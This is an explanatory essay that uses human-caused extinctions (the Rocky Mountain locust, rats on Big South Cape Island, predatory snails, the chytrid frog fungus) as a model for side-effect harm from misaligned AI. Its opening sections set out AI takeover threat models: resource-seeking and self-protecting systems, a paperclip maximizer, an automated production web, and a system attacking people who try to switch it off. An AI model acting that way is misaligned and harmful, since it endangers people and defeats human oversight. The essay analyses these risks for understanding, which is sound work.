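# Harm as a side effect: human-driven extinctions as a model for misaligned AI

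## Natural hazards, targeted attacks and side effects

An earthquake kills people without anyone causing it. In a massacre, the killers want their victims dead, or want something they can get only by killing them. When a power company dams a river and the rising water drowns the ants in an anthill, the company causes their deaths without intending to.

Much of the damage that people have done to other species, and some of what rulers have done to other people, was a side effect, as with the flooded anthill. Farmers, traders and officials wanted land, goods or revenue, and those who depended on the same land or grain died. Several writers on artificial intelligence compare this history to the risk from a misaligned AI, a system whose effective goals differ from those its makers or users intended. They worry less that such a system would hate people than that it would be very good at pursuing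 something else. Whether AI fits the comparison is disputed, and some terms need to be defined before anyone can test it.

### Three kinds of harm

A natural hazard is a harmful process that no agent causes, such as an earthquake or an asteroid impact. A targeted attack is harm an agent intends, either as an end or as a means. Side-effect harm is harm an agent causes while pursuing a goal that does not include harming the victim.

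A rough test for distinguishing side-effect harm from a targeted attack is whether the agent's plan would have failed if the victims had escaped unhurt. A massacre would have failed, because its aim was to kill them. When a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill, the ants' deaths are a side effect, since the dam would generate just as much power if they had moved out the week before.

One would expect side-effect harm above all from an indifferent optimizer, an agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal and gives no weight to the victims' welfare. Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximizes G(a) + w·V(a), where G(a) measures how far the action advances the agent's goal and V(a) measures how well everyone else fares. The weight w is negative for a malicious agent, zero for an indifferent one and positive for a considerate one. Suppose also that a high dam would yield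 101 units of power and flood a valley, while a lower dam would yield 100 and spare it. If w is zero, the agent chooses the high dam whether the valley holds an anthill or a town. If w is even 0.01, it chooses the lower dam when the flood would reduce the inhabitants' welfare by more than 100 units.

An optimizer that gives zero weight to the valley's inhabitants may well leave them alive if sparing the valley does not hinder its goal, or if they are useful. It has a reason to attack them deliberately if they are likely to sabotage the dam, because getting rid of them would then serve its goal. Agents who do care about their victims also cause harm as a side effect when they care too little or do not understand the effects of their actions.

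The word "accident" describes side-effect harm poorly. In a pure accident, something happens that the agent also wanted to avoid, such as a dam bursting, whereas side-effect harm occurs when the dam works as designed. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the usual vocabulary on these grounds in the discussion under his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), writing that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He argued that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted and so excuses developers. Some of those who replied understood the word differently. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and drives through the front door of a shop, which most people would call an accident and also the driver's fault.

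Negligence is also distinct, because it means failing to take the care owed to the victim. It can cause a dam to burst, if the builders skimped on concrete, or a village to be flooded, if nobody surveyed the valley. If a company surveyed the valley, found the village and flooded it anyway, it overlooked nothing and its conduct may be worse than negligent, but the harm is still a side effect.

### Four routes to the victim

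An agent can cause side-effect harm by harvesting its victim. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives two examples: people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to. Of the routes to side-effect harm, harvesting is the closest to a targeted attack. By the test above, each mink's death is a chosen means, because the trapper needs the animal dead. The extinction is still a side effect, because the trapper doesn't need the species to vanish and is in fact worse off when it does.

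The victim may instead lose what it lives on, because the agent takes the land, water, food or energy for itself. The agent doesn't have to touch the victim or even notice it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a story of this type about a "production web", a group of fully automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing that come to trade mainly with one another. The companies supply people with cheap goods for years. Once they no longer need human customers or workers, they keep expanding and deplete arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

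Poisoning by a by-product can harm a victim that has nothing the agent wants. Critch and Russell give the example of algal blooms, which take energy from the sun and materials from the sea and sometimes release toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. Algae are not agents in the sense used here, but a factory that discharges waste into a river does the same thing in pursuit of a goal. Unlike displacement, poisoning depends on what the agent releases rather than what it takes in, so a small quantity of a sufficiently toxic substance can do far more damage than the size of the activity would suggest.

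Lastly, the agent may bring along another organism, such as the rats on a trading ship, and that organism kills the victim by eating it, competing with it or infecting it. Because the organism breeds, the harm can keep growing after the ship has left, and the shipowner may never learn of it.

### Reference classes, base rates and heavy tails

Understanding how such harm happens is not enough to estimate how likely it is. Some forecasters start with the casualty records of past wars and disasters to estimate the risk from AI. Those events are their reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one to serve as evidence about it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class.

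Take an invented record of 100 disasters:

| Deaths in each event | Number of events | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 91.0% |

Ten of the 100 events killed at least 10,000 people, so the base rate for a disaster of that size is 10%. Suppose 20 of the events were wars, including six of the ten large ones. The base rate is then 30% for wars (six in 20) and 5% for everything else (four in 80). A forecaster who thinks the new danger resembles a war therefore starts from a figure six times as high as one who thinks it resembles the other events. Forecasters cannot tell from the record which comparison is right.

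The harm in the table is also heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. The typical event killed 100 people, but the average is 10,990 because one event caused most of the deaths. If the record had stopped just before that event, the average would have been 1,000. For this reason, short records usually make heavy-tailed harm look milder than it is.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of AI research directions, estimate the risk of human extinction from natural hazards. They note that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries and apply Laplace's law of succession, a rule for events that have seldom or never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no extinctions in 100 centuries,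 the chance for the coming century is 1/102, or just under 1%. Critch and Krueger call this use of the rule naive and treat the result as an upper limit. The estimate covers only natural hazards, because the reference class contains nothing else. They think that if humanity does die out within a century, human activity will almost certainly have caused it, and the past 100 centuries provide little evidence about that risk.

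### How the comparison entered writing on AI

The comparison with species that humans have displaced goes back at least to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec described how mammals from North America eliminated almost all the marsupials of South America within a few thousand years of the rise of the isthmus of Panama. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, "as humans have affected countless species". Robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space, and "incidentally" raise prices beyond what people could afford. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people with the proceeds.

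In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added what became the standard example, in which well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligent system the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the history of two more general claims behind the example. Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kinder. If both are right, a powerful system would want resources that people are using, and its intelligence alone would give it no reason not to take them.

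The best-known wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008; draft dated 31 August 2006), which describes an AI that can rearrange matter on a vast scale and does so without considering what happens to living things. Such an AI neither hates nor loves anyone, Yudkowsky wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." A later version, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted in order to answer it, says that leaving people alive is an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximizer. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

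The flooded anthill comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who used it in October 2015 in reply to a teacher whose students kept bringing up the *Terminator* films. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote in the answer, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project can drown the ants without hating them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem from the weaker party's side in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calling it "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human line, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people can avoid being in the same position with machines more intelligent than themselves.

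Of these comparisons, Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes harvest, Hawking's anthill describes displacement, and the gorilla problem concerns dependence, leaving open what the stronger party will do. A 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the online magazine UnHerd, still quotes the line about atoms and adds that humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct "without even meaning to". A single anthill or isthmus is thin evidence, because it shows that such harm can happen but not how often.

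### Where risk taxonomies put indifference

Published lists of AI risks rarely treat indifference as a separate category. A common scheme divides risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this scheme considers only the last step before the harm, and added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives. They cite the view that European railways, which worked as intended and were not misused, helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

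A fatal crash in 2018 shows how the classes overlap. An Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. The crash looks like an accident, but the danger to pedestrians was also a side effect of the engineers' effort to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

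Critch and Russell include indifference in their taxonomy of societal-scale harms from AI, which sorts harms with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology. If no unified group made it, the harm counts as diffusion of responsibility. If a group made it but expected no major impact, the harm is "bigger than expected"; if the group expected a major impact but no substantial risk, it is "worse than expected". If the makers foresaw the harm but did not intend it, it counts as "willful indifference", and if they intended it, as criminal or state weaponization. Their example of willful indifference is a company whose automated testing learns to win users by getting them to cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds a convenient time to change its profitable strategy.

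In that scheme, the company is the indifferent party. Critch and Russell classify the production web, in which the automated companies themselves cause harm as a side effect, under diffusion of responsibility. A misaligned AI built by a single firm could fall under "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", depending on what the firm foresaw. *Overview of catastrophic AI risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses four other headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It defines rogue AIs by how hard they are to control, so the category covers both hostile and indifferent systems.

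Classifying harms by the conduct of the system's makers suits regulators, who need someone to hold to account, but it can give a different answer from classifying them by the agent that does the harm. For example, a firm might release a system it knows is dangerous because the product is profitable, and the system might then attack the people trying to switch it off. That would be willful indifference by the firm and a targeted attack by the system.

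## The Rocky Mountain locust, destroyed by ploughing

The Rocky Mountain locust (*Melanoplus spretus*) was a grasshopper of the western United States and Canada that in some years swarmed across the Great Plains and ate settlers' crops. The settlers tried to destroy it and failed. It vanished anyway within about thirty years of its largest recorded swarm, most likely because farmers had ploughed, irrigated and grazed the few valleys where it lived between swarms. The case allows an unusually direct comparison between deliberate attempts to destroy a species and harm done to it as a side effect of farming.

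### The swarm of 1875

In June 1875, locusts passed over Plattsmouth, Nebraska, for days. Albert Child, a physician who kept weather records there, estimated the swarm's size. He telegraphed towns to the east and west and found that the locusts formed a continuous line 110 miles across. He put their speed at 15 miles an hour and assumed that they flew day and night for five days. On those figures, the swarm would have been 1,800 miles long and covered 198,000 square miles, an area larger than California. In a letter published in the *Second Report of the United States Entomological Commission* (1880), Child called the result "utterly incredible" but saw no way to dismiss it.

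The estimate depends heavily on whether the locusts flew at night. Child could see them for only six or seven hours a day, and if they flew only during those hours, the swarm covered about 54,000 square miles. He thought they also flew at night because he saw none come down in the evening, and in the morning they were already passing overhead while locusts on the ground were still too cold to take off.

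Child did not count the insects, so later writers had to assume a density. The usual figure of 3.5 trillion implies about two locusts for every three square feet, and a higher estimate of 12.5 trillion implies more than two per square foot. Jeffrey Lockwood, an entomologist at the University of Wyoming, gave a figure of 10 billion in a 2003 article for High Country News. That would be one locust per 550 square feet, which seems far too few to darken the sky, and Lockwood's book *Locust*, published a year later, gives 3.5 trillion. Even if the locusts rested at night, the same density would give nearly a trillion. For the whole species at its peak, Times Higher Education reports an estimate of 15 trillion insects weighing 8.5 million tons, compared with 11 million tons for the bison.

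The locusts ate wheat, leather, laundry and the wool on living sheep. Animal Diversity Web's *Melanoplus spretus* puts crop damage between 1873 and 1877 at more than $200 million. Many families abandoned their homesteads, and the army gave food, blankets and clothing to others.

### The campaign against the locust

In 1877 Missouri offered a bounty of a dollar a bushel for locusts collected in March, falling to ten cents by June. Nebraska passed a law the same year requiring residents aged 16 to 60 to spend at least two days killing locusts at hatching time or pay a $10 fine. Farmers dragged metal pans coated with coal tar or molasses through their fields and burned what stuck to them. The pans could collect 20 bushels a day, according to the McCook Gazette's *Grasshopper invasion*, but nothing the farmers tried did much good.

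Congress set up the Entomological Commission in 1877 to find something better. Its three members, Charles Riley, Cyrus Thomas and Alpheus Packard, considered burning the prairie in spring, after the young had hatched but before they could fly. Farmers in north-western Iowa had already carefully tried this, but as many young locusts as before then ate their wheat. The eggs hatched at different times, so some locusts had wings before others had hatched. Many of the young also gathered on bare patches that the fire did not reach. Riley imported two dozen English rooks to eat the locusts, but all except one soon died.

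The scale of the task also discouraged the commission. The locusts scattered their eggs over at least 500,000 square miles, though in most years the eggs themselves occupied no more than 25,000 or 30,000. Thomas and Riley disagreed about how useful burning was, but neither expected to exterminate the species. In *The Rocky Mountain Locust*, his chapter of the commission's report, Riley wrote that he had "no hope nor idea" that people could ever exterminate it across such a large region.

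The commission recommended settlement instead. It proposed giving a railway company a belt of public land fifty or sixty miles wide, from the Black Hills through Montana, if the company built irrigation works. Farmers there could kill young locusts before they migrated, and killing thousands in the breeding grounds would do as much good as killing millions on the plains. Packard predicted that within ten or twenty years settlement might wipe out the locust in many places and greatly reduce its numbers elsewhere.

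The swarms subsided when the weather turned wetter in the late 1870s. Entomologists expected them to return with the next drought, but they never did. In 1902, the Canadian entomologist Norman Criddle collected specimens in Manitoba that most accounts treat as the last live ones, although there is a record of three from Colorado in 1904.

### Lockwood and DeBrey's explanation

In 1990 Lockwood and Larry DeBrey proposed that farming had destroyed the locust's refuges. In their account, drought crowded the insects together, which made them swarm. The swarms laid eggs across the plains, but the young that hatched there generally did poorly, and after an outbreak the species' range shrank back to its permanent breeding grounds. These refuges were patches of sandy soil near streams in the river valleys of Wyoming and Montana. Their total area is poorly known, with estimates ranging from 3 to 3,000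 square miles.

In the 1880s, while the locust was confined to these patches, settlers moved into the same valleys. They ploughed the soil, diverted streams to irrigate it, grazed cattle and sheep on the banks and removed the beavers. Ploughing or trampling can break up or bury the eggs that grasshoppers lay in the soil, and flooding can drown them. Once the eggs in the refuges were gone, no locusts remained to start another outbreak when the next drought came.

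Lockwood says he got the idea while preparing a class on the monarch butterfly, which ranges across much of North America in summer but winters in a few patches of Mexican forest. A logging crew could destroy the butterfly there in weeks.

Several kinds of evidence fit the ploughing explanation. Riley had written that the breeding grounds lay in "limited areas", mainly richer valleys and strips along watercourses, and he had a map drawn to show how small they were. In *Locust*, a review of Lockwood's book, the entomologist Theodore Hopkins (2005) explains that Lockwood compared the commission's information with settlement records. Other researchers had shown that grasshopper eggs fail to hatch when ploughing disturbs the soil around them.

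Lockwood and his students also searched glaciers for swarms that had come down on the ice. They found intact locusts at Knife Point Glacier in Wyoming. In *Preserved insect fauna of glaciers of Fremont County in Wyoming*, Lockwood, Debrey and colleagues (1994) identified the locusts by measuring their jaws and legs, and dated the main deposit to about 140 years earlier, give or take 50. Lockwood's 2003 article puts it in the early 1600s. On either date, the layers of ice record swarms at irregular intervals over some 300 years. Booms and collapses were therefore normal for the species and began long before the settlers arrived. Lockwood acknowledged that the glacier evidence does little to explain why the locust failed to recover from its last collapse.

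The evidence that the locust died out because farming destroyed its refuges is circumstantial, because nobody saw the locusts disappear from a valley. In the 1990s Lockwood and his students searched valleys near Yellowstone National Park that had never been ploughed or grazed by cattle, but found no survivors. If ploughing and grazing were the whole explanation, some locusts might have survived there. Perhaps each valley depended on newcomers from the others to restore its population after a bad year, so losing most of the valleys doomed the rest. Lockwood's later paper *The fate of the Rocky Mountain locust, Melanoplus spretus Walsh* considers this dependence, along with changes in the forests, but still describes habitat destruction as the accepted explanation.

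### Rival explanations

The most radical alternative is that no species died out. Crowding changes a locust's behaviour and gives it longer wings and a darker colour, so entomologists long debated whether *M. spretus* was only the swarming phase of the migratory grasshopper, *M. sanguinipes*, which is still common. Hopkins thinks studies of male genitalia and DNA have settled the question. *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper* (2004) is more cautious: it found some evidence that the locust was closer to another living species, *M. bruneri*, but could not rule out that *M. sanguinipes* was its nearest relative. Lockwood and colleagues also found swarms of *M. sanguinipes* in the same glacier ice as the locusts and could tell the two apart, which would be odd if swarming turned one into the other.

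The DNA also makes inbreeding an unlikely cause. Two locusts picked at random differed at about 1.15% of the positions sequenced, so the species had not lost its genetic variety.

Other proposals attribute the extinction to different changes in the habitat. Bison may have kept the grassland in a condition that suited the locust, and hunters had almost exterminated the bison by the mid-1880s. Fires set by Native Americans, which had also shaped the prairie, became rarer. Farmers planted alfalfa in the breeding area, and laboratory studies found that young grasshoppers grow poorly on it. Lockwood found none of the older explanations satisfactory, but several of these changes happened in the same decades and their effects are hard to separate. The Mississippi Entomological Museum's *Rocky Mountain Locust* (2021) describes the exact causes as still under debate.

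Much of this disagreement makes little difference to whether the locust's extinction counts as side-effect harm. People killed the bison, suppressed the fires and planted the alfalfa, but not to get rid of locusts. Only a natural change in climate, or the phase theory, would rule the case out.

Lockwood overstates the case when he calls the extinction "a complete accident", since the commission had recommended settlement partly to control the locust and Packard had forecast some of the result. The farmers also wanted the locust dead, and some destroyed its eggs on purpose. But they took up land in the valleys for its soil, water and grass. A farm there would have produced the same grain if the locusts had bred somewhere else, so by the test in the previous section the loss of the refuges was a side effect.

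### Why numbers gave no protection

Although it numbered in the trillions, the locust was vulnerable because it occupied so few places at its lowest point. Even on the largest estimate, its refuges covered 3,000 square miles, less than 1% of the roughly 400,000 that Riley assigned to the permanent region. In dry country, farmers and locusts both needed the ground near streams, so a small amount of farming could destroy most of the refuges. If settlers had taken 1% of the region at random, they would probably have destroyed only about 1% of the refuges. Land conversion elsewhere is often not random either, because farmers take the most productive ground first.

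Ploughing also continued in years when locusts were scarce, which was when the species was easiest to destroy. A campaign against a pest tends to slacken as the pest becomes rare, because each kill takes more effort and people stop worrying. A bounty paid by the bushel, for example, gives farmers little reason to collect locusts when there are too few to fill one. Riley warned that "indifference and forgetfulness" would set in during quiet years. Farmers kept ploughing through those years because it was profitable whether or not any locusts remained.

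### When people have tried to eradicate a species

Lockwood told a radio reporter that the locust was the only pest species people had driven to extinction (Feidt, 2002, *A little history on the Rocky Mountain locust*). The claim is plausible for crop-eating insects but not for everything people have regarded as a pest. Sheep farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing their animals, and the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for it between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Habitat loss, dogs and possibly disease contributed to its extinction, but the bounties were a deliberate attack on a scarce, slow-breeding animal. Bounties are much more dangerous to such a species than to an insect that lays dozens of eggs.

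Deliberate eradication has also worked against two viruses. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 2011 international agencies declared the world free of rinderpest, a disease of cattle. Both campaigns had effective vaccines, and neither virus could persist indefinitely in wild animals. As smallpox grew rarer, health workers focused on finding the remaining cases and vaccinating the people around them, which stopped the virus from spreading.

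Many other campaigns have failed. The World Health Organization launched a programme to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969. The United States began a large spraying campaign against imported fire ants in 1957, but the ants kept spreading. China's 1958 campaign against sparrows did not eliminate them.

This record doesn't show that people are better at destroying species by accident than on purpose. Failed campaigns are easy to count because they had a stated aim, but nobody keeps a list of the species that farming might have destroyed and did not, such as the migratory grasshopper, which survived the same ploughs. The campaign against the locust was also short and badly aimed. Farmers fought the insects mostly in their own fields during outbreaks, when there were trillions of them. Had they known how small an area the species would shrink to, they could have attacked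 its refuges in the 1880s, over at most about a tenth of the area that the commission thought eggs covered in an ordinary year. That might well have destroyed the species, as the settlers who ploughed the valleys did without needing to know where the refuges were.

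## Rats, predatory snails and a frog fungus carried by trade

The settlers who destroyed the locust's refuges had to plough or graze each valley themselves, but people may need to introduce a predator or a disease only once, because it then spreads without their help. Rats, a predatory snail and a fungus that infects frogs have all wiped out species this way. People brought the rats by mistake and released the snail on purpose, and they probably spread the fungus for decades before anyone knew it existed.

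### The rats of Big South Cape Island

Big South Cape Island, or Taukihepa, is about four square miles of scrub, forest and heath off Stewart Island in southern New Zealand. Rats had overrun most of the country, but this island had none, so naturalists valued it as a refuge for native birds. Māori families visited for six to eight weeks each autumn to harvest muttonbirds, the young of the sooty shearwater. They came on fishing boats, which they moored to the shore with ropes.

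*The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) describes the rat invasion of the island. Brian Bell and Don Merton surveyed the island in 1961, and Bell advised the families on how to keep rats off it. By May 1963 something was gnawing the potatoes in one of the huts. Early in 1964 the families found that rats had stripped the wallpaper as high as they could reach, to eat the paste. By April most of the birds had gone from the northern half of the island. When a rescue team arrived in August, most of the island was silent. Robins and fernbirds had disappeared, and the team could find no seeds or seedlings in the forest.

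The team tried to move the remaining birds to smaller islands without rats. It caught 36 South Island saddlebacks, and their descendants survive today. It also caught nine Stead's bush wrens, but they needed live insects, and the rats had eaten most of those too. Three wrens died in captivity, and the team moved the other six to a nearby island, where visitors last saw one in 1972. The team caught only three Stewart Island snipe; one escaped and two died. The greater short-tailed bat also disappeared. Nobody tried to save it, because zoologists did not yet know that it was a separate species.

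The rats wiped out the snipe, but the weka, a flightless rail that people introduced in the 1920s, had probably already made it rare. By the time the rats arrived, the snipe had retreated to the top of the island in very low numbers.

Some scientists doubted that the rats were to blame. Sir Robert Falla, who chaired the Nature Conservation Council, had opposed intervening in 1964 because he expected the birds and rats to reach a balance. At a symposium in 1976, many eminent ecologists still did not believe that rats had caused the extinctions. The usual explanation for the decline of New Zealand's birds was habitat loss, but the forest on Big South Cape was still standing, and the birds vanished within about two years of the first signs of rats. After conservationists poisoned the rats in 2006, land birds, insects and plants increased.

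The case is close to the border between a side effect and an accident. Nobody on the boats gained from the rats, and the families lost their stores. But the boats were working normally when they brought the rats, and the harvest did not depend on the wrens dying.

### How many extinctions involve introduced predators

In *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, an article for The Conversation, members of a team led by the ecologist Tim Doherty report that introduced mammals helped drive 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species extinct worldwide. That is 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. Rodents contributed to 75 and cats to 63, with some species counted under both.

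Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) report in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, that introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of animals and plants but were the only known cause of 16%. The 16% includes two species of rice rat from the Galápagos Islands, for which the black rat is the only documented cause of extinction. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, linked introduced species to 58% of extinctions of bird species since 1500 and hunting to 52%. These shares total 110%, so at least a tenth of the extinct bird species faced both threats.

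Most of these losses happened on islands, where many animals had evolved without such predators. Some of the introductions were deliberate, so the totals measure the damage done by introduced species, not how often ships carried them by mistake.

### A predator released to protect crops

*Partula* are tree snails of the Pacific islands that give birth to live young. French Polynesia had 51 species, and nearly every one was native to a single island. In 1974 a biological control programme released the rosy wolf snail (*Euglandina*) on Tahiti to control the giant African snail, an introduced farm pest. The rosy wolf snail hunts other snails by following their slime trails. It was also released on the neighbouring island of Moorea in 1977. Nobody monitored either release, and the first survey of the predator's effects came only in 1980.

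Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, reconstructs the collapse from scattered surveys. By 1982 the wolf snail had spread widely over Moorea. In 1986 *Partula* survived there only in a valley in the far south that the predator had not reached, and six months later they had disappeared from that valley too. On Huahine, another of the Society Islands, surveyors found *Partula* abundant in 1991, but by 1994 the wolf snail had arrived and eaten almost all of them.

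According to Gerlach, 75% of the *Partula* species vanished from the wild within a decade. Of the 51 in French Polynesia, at least 39 did not survive the invasion and another eight are probably extinct. The family of Pacific tree snails that includes *Partula* has lost 52% of its species. The programme also failed to control the giant African snail.

The release targeted the giant African snail and harmed other snails as a side effect. The programme's aim did not depend on the wolf snail eating *Partula*. The programme chose the wolf snail because it was a predator, whereas boats carried rats to Big South Cape by accident.

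### The arithmetic of the collapse

In a year, a wolf snail eats 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails, and an adult *Partula* bears between 4 and 41 young, depending on the species. If every newborn lived and nothing else killed the snails, a population of the slowest-breeding species would need 11 to 13 adults to feed one wolf snail without shrinking, and a population of the fastest-breeding species would need just over one.

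The effect therefore depended on the number of predators. On the island of Raiatea in 1992 there were 3,000 wolf snails per hectare. The highest density of *Partula* before the invasion was 36,667 per hectare, or about 12 for each wolf snail. At 45 to 52 *Partula* a year, each wolf snail would eat its 12 in about three months. Gerlach's estimate of predation in the area is lower, at 45,450 *Partula* per hectare per year, or about 15 for each wolf snail. At that rate the *Partula* would last almost ten months.

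Neither figure allows for births. Twelve adults bearing four young each would produce 48 a year, about as many as one wolf snail eats, and most species bred faster than that. But *Partula* populations seem to have been stable before the invasion, so other deaths must already have been offsetting the births, and the wolf snail's kills came on top of those deaths. The wolf snail also ate adults and young alike, so births fell along with the population.

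Young snails also had little time to mature. *Partula taeniata* takes 298 days to bear its first young, and *P. suturalis* 545. Even on Gerlach's lower estimate, the predators could eat the whole population in about 295 days.

### Why collectors did less damage

People had been killing *Partula* in large numbers for decades. Islanders made necklaces from about 250 shells each and crowns from about 500. According to a 1937 museum note, collectors on Huahine took one species "by the tens of thousands" and shipped the shells to Tahiti. Biologists took even more. Henry Crampton collected 400,000 snails across the islands in the early 20th century, and Jim Murray and Bryan Clarke took about 100,000 from Moorea between 1962 and 1968.

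When Murray and Clarke compared Crampton's records with what they found in 1962, they concluded that differences in collecting sites could explain any notable changes. Their own large collection held only as many snails as lived on seven to nine hectares of Moorea at normal densities of 11,200 to 15,000 per hectare. The necklace makers used only adults, which left the young to replace them. By Gerlach's lower estimate, the wolf snails on a single hectare of Raiatea ate enough *Partula* each year to make about 180 necklaces.

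Collecting may still have done some local harm. In the 1990s *Partula* were much scarcer and less genetically diverse on Huahine than on Tahiti or Moorea, which heavy collecting could explain. Gerlach thinks too little evidence survives to measure the effect.

### The snails that survived

Since 2004, surveyors have found tree snails of the *Partula* family in 35 valleys on Tahiti and 11 on Moorea. Others survive on high peaks, where wolf snails arrive only occasionally and in small numbers. Several survivors breed quickly or live high in the trees, but neither trait guaranteed survival. *P. suturalis* bore about 25 young a year in captivity, more than *P. taeniata*, yet of the two, only *P. taeniata* survived in the wild.

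Small groups of tree snails keep disappearing while others turn up elsewhere in the same valley. Gerlach infers that the groups form loosely connected populations, so a wolf snail that finds one group does not find them all. In the monitoring plots, he found no significant relationship between the numbers of predators and tree snails. This is weak evidence that predators no longer matter, because many visits found no tree snails and the predator counts were incomplete.

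Conservationists had also taken some species into captivity before they disappeared. *P. tohiveana* fell to a low of four individuals, and in 2025 the breeding programme re-established it in the wild.

### A fungus in the skin of frogs

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, is a fungus that lives in the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* (Zipkin and DiRenzo, 2022) describes how a swimming spore burrows into the skin and grows into a capsule, which releases more spores within days or weeks. Some of these reinfect the same animal, and others reach new hosts through contact or water.

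The fungus causes a disease called chytridiomycosis. Whether an infected animal survives depends largely on the number of spores. A heavy infection thickens the skin and upsets the body's balance of water and salts until the heart stops.

*Witnessing extinction in real time* (2018) is a field biologist's account of an outbreak of the frog fungus in Central America. She returned to a protected site in December 1996 and found the habitat intact and the weather perfect for frogs. But many of the frogs her team caught died in their hands, and over the next few weeks they found dozens more dead or dying. Scientists did not formally describe the fungus until 1999.

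The strain behind the worst outbreaks may have come from Asia. De León, Zumbado-Ulate and colleagues (2019), in *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*, cite evidence that Bd is genetically very diverse in South Korea. One lineage there has features suggesting it may be the source of the global strain, which emerged in the 20th century.

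Trade in live amphibians is a likely way the fungus crossed the oceans. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013) reports chytrid infections among amphibians in pet shops and warns that escaped animals could infect wild ones. These infections show that trade can move the fungus, but not which shipments carried it to which country.

Costa Rica's infection records are hard to explain by a single, sudden arrival of Bd. Around 1987, half of the amphibian species at Monteverde disappeared, including the golden toad. De León and colleagues tested 1,016 museum specimens of frogs and toads and found infected animals from as early as 1964. Between 4% and 5% of specimens from the 1960s and 1970s carried Bd, compared with nearly 12% from the 1980s, when infections also appeared across much more of the country. The fungus may have spread slowly at first or arrived more than once. A milder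 strain may also have been there already. The tests did not identify the strains, so they cannot show which of these happened.

### The dispute over the fungus's toll

In 2019 a team led by the ecologist Ben Scheele estimated that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which had gone extinct. The figures spread widely, but other amphibian researchers questioned the evidence for them.

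In *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020), Lambert, Womack and colleagues reported that they could not use the published data to reproduce how Scheele's team had classified the evidence for each species. For 21 entries in one category, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Lambert and colleagues agreed that disease was a serious threat to amphibians, but thought the number of species affected was still unknown.

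In *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020), Scheele, Garner and colleagues stood by the figure of at least 501. They said their critics had taken a narrow approach and evaluated the evidence incompletely.

Heard, Smith and Ripp had already made this argument in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011). They examined 421 species that the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species, described as threatened by the fungus, and found confirmed disease in only about 15%. For most of the others, assessors had listed the fungus as a precaution.

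A lack of confirmed infections is weak evidence that the fungus was harmless, because many frogs vanished before anyone knew what to test for, and vanished species leave few bodies. But a species that declined at the same time as its infected neighbours may have done so for another reason. The figure of 501 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate that relies partly on expert judgement. There is much stronger evidence that Bd can wipe out the frogs in a healthy forest, because researchers have watched it happen.

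All nine species of Costa Rica's robber frogs had declined, but De León and colleagues describe apparent recoveries among them and in some highland populations of harlequin frogs and tree frogs. The reason for these recoveries is unclear.

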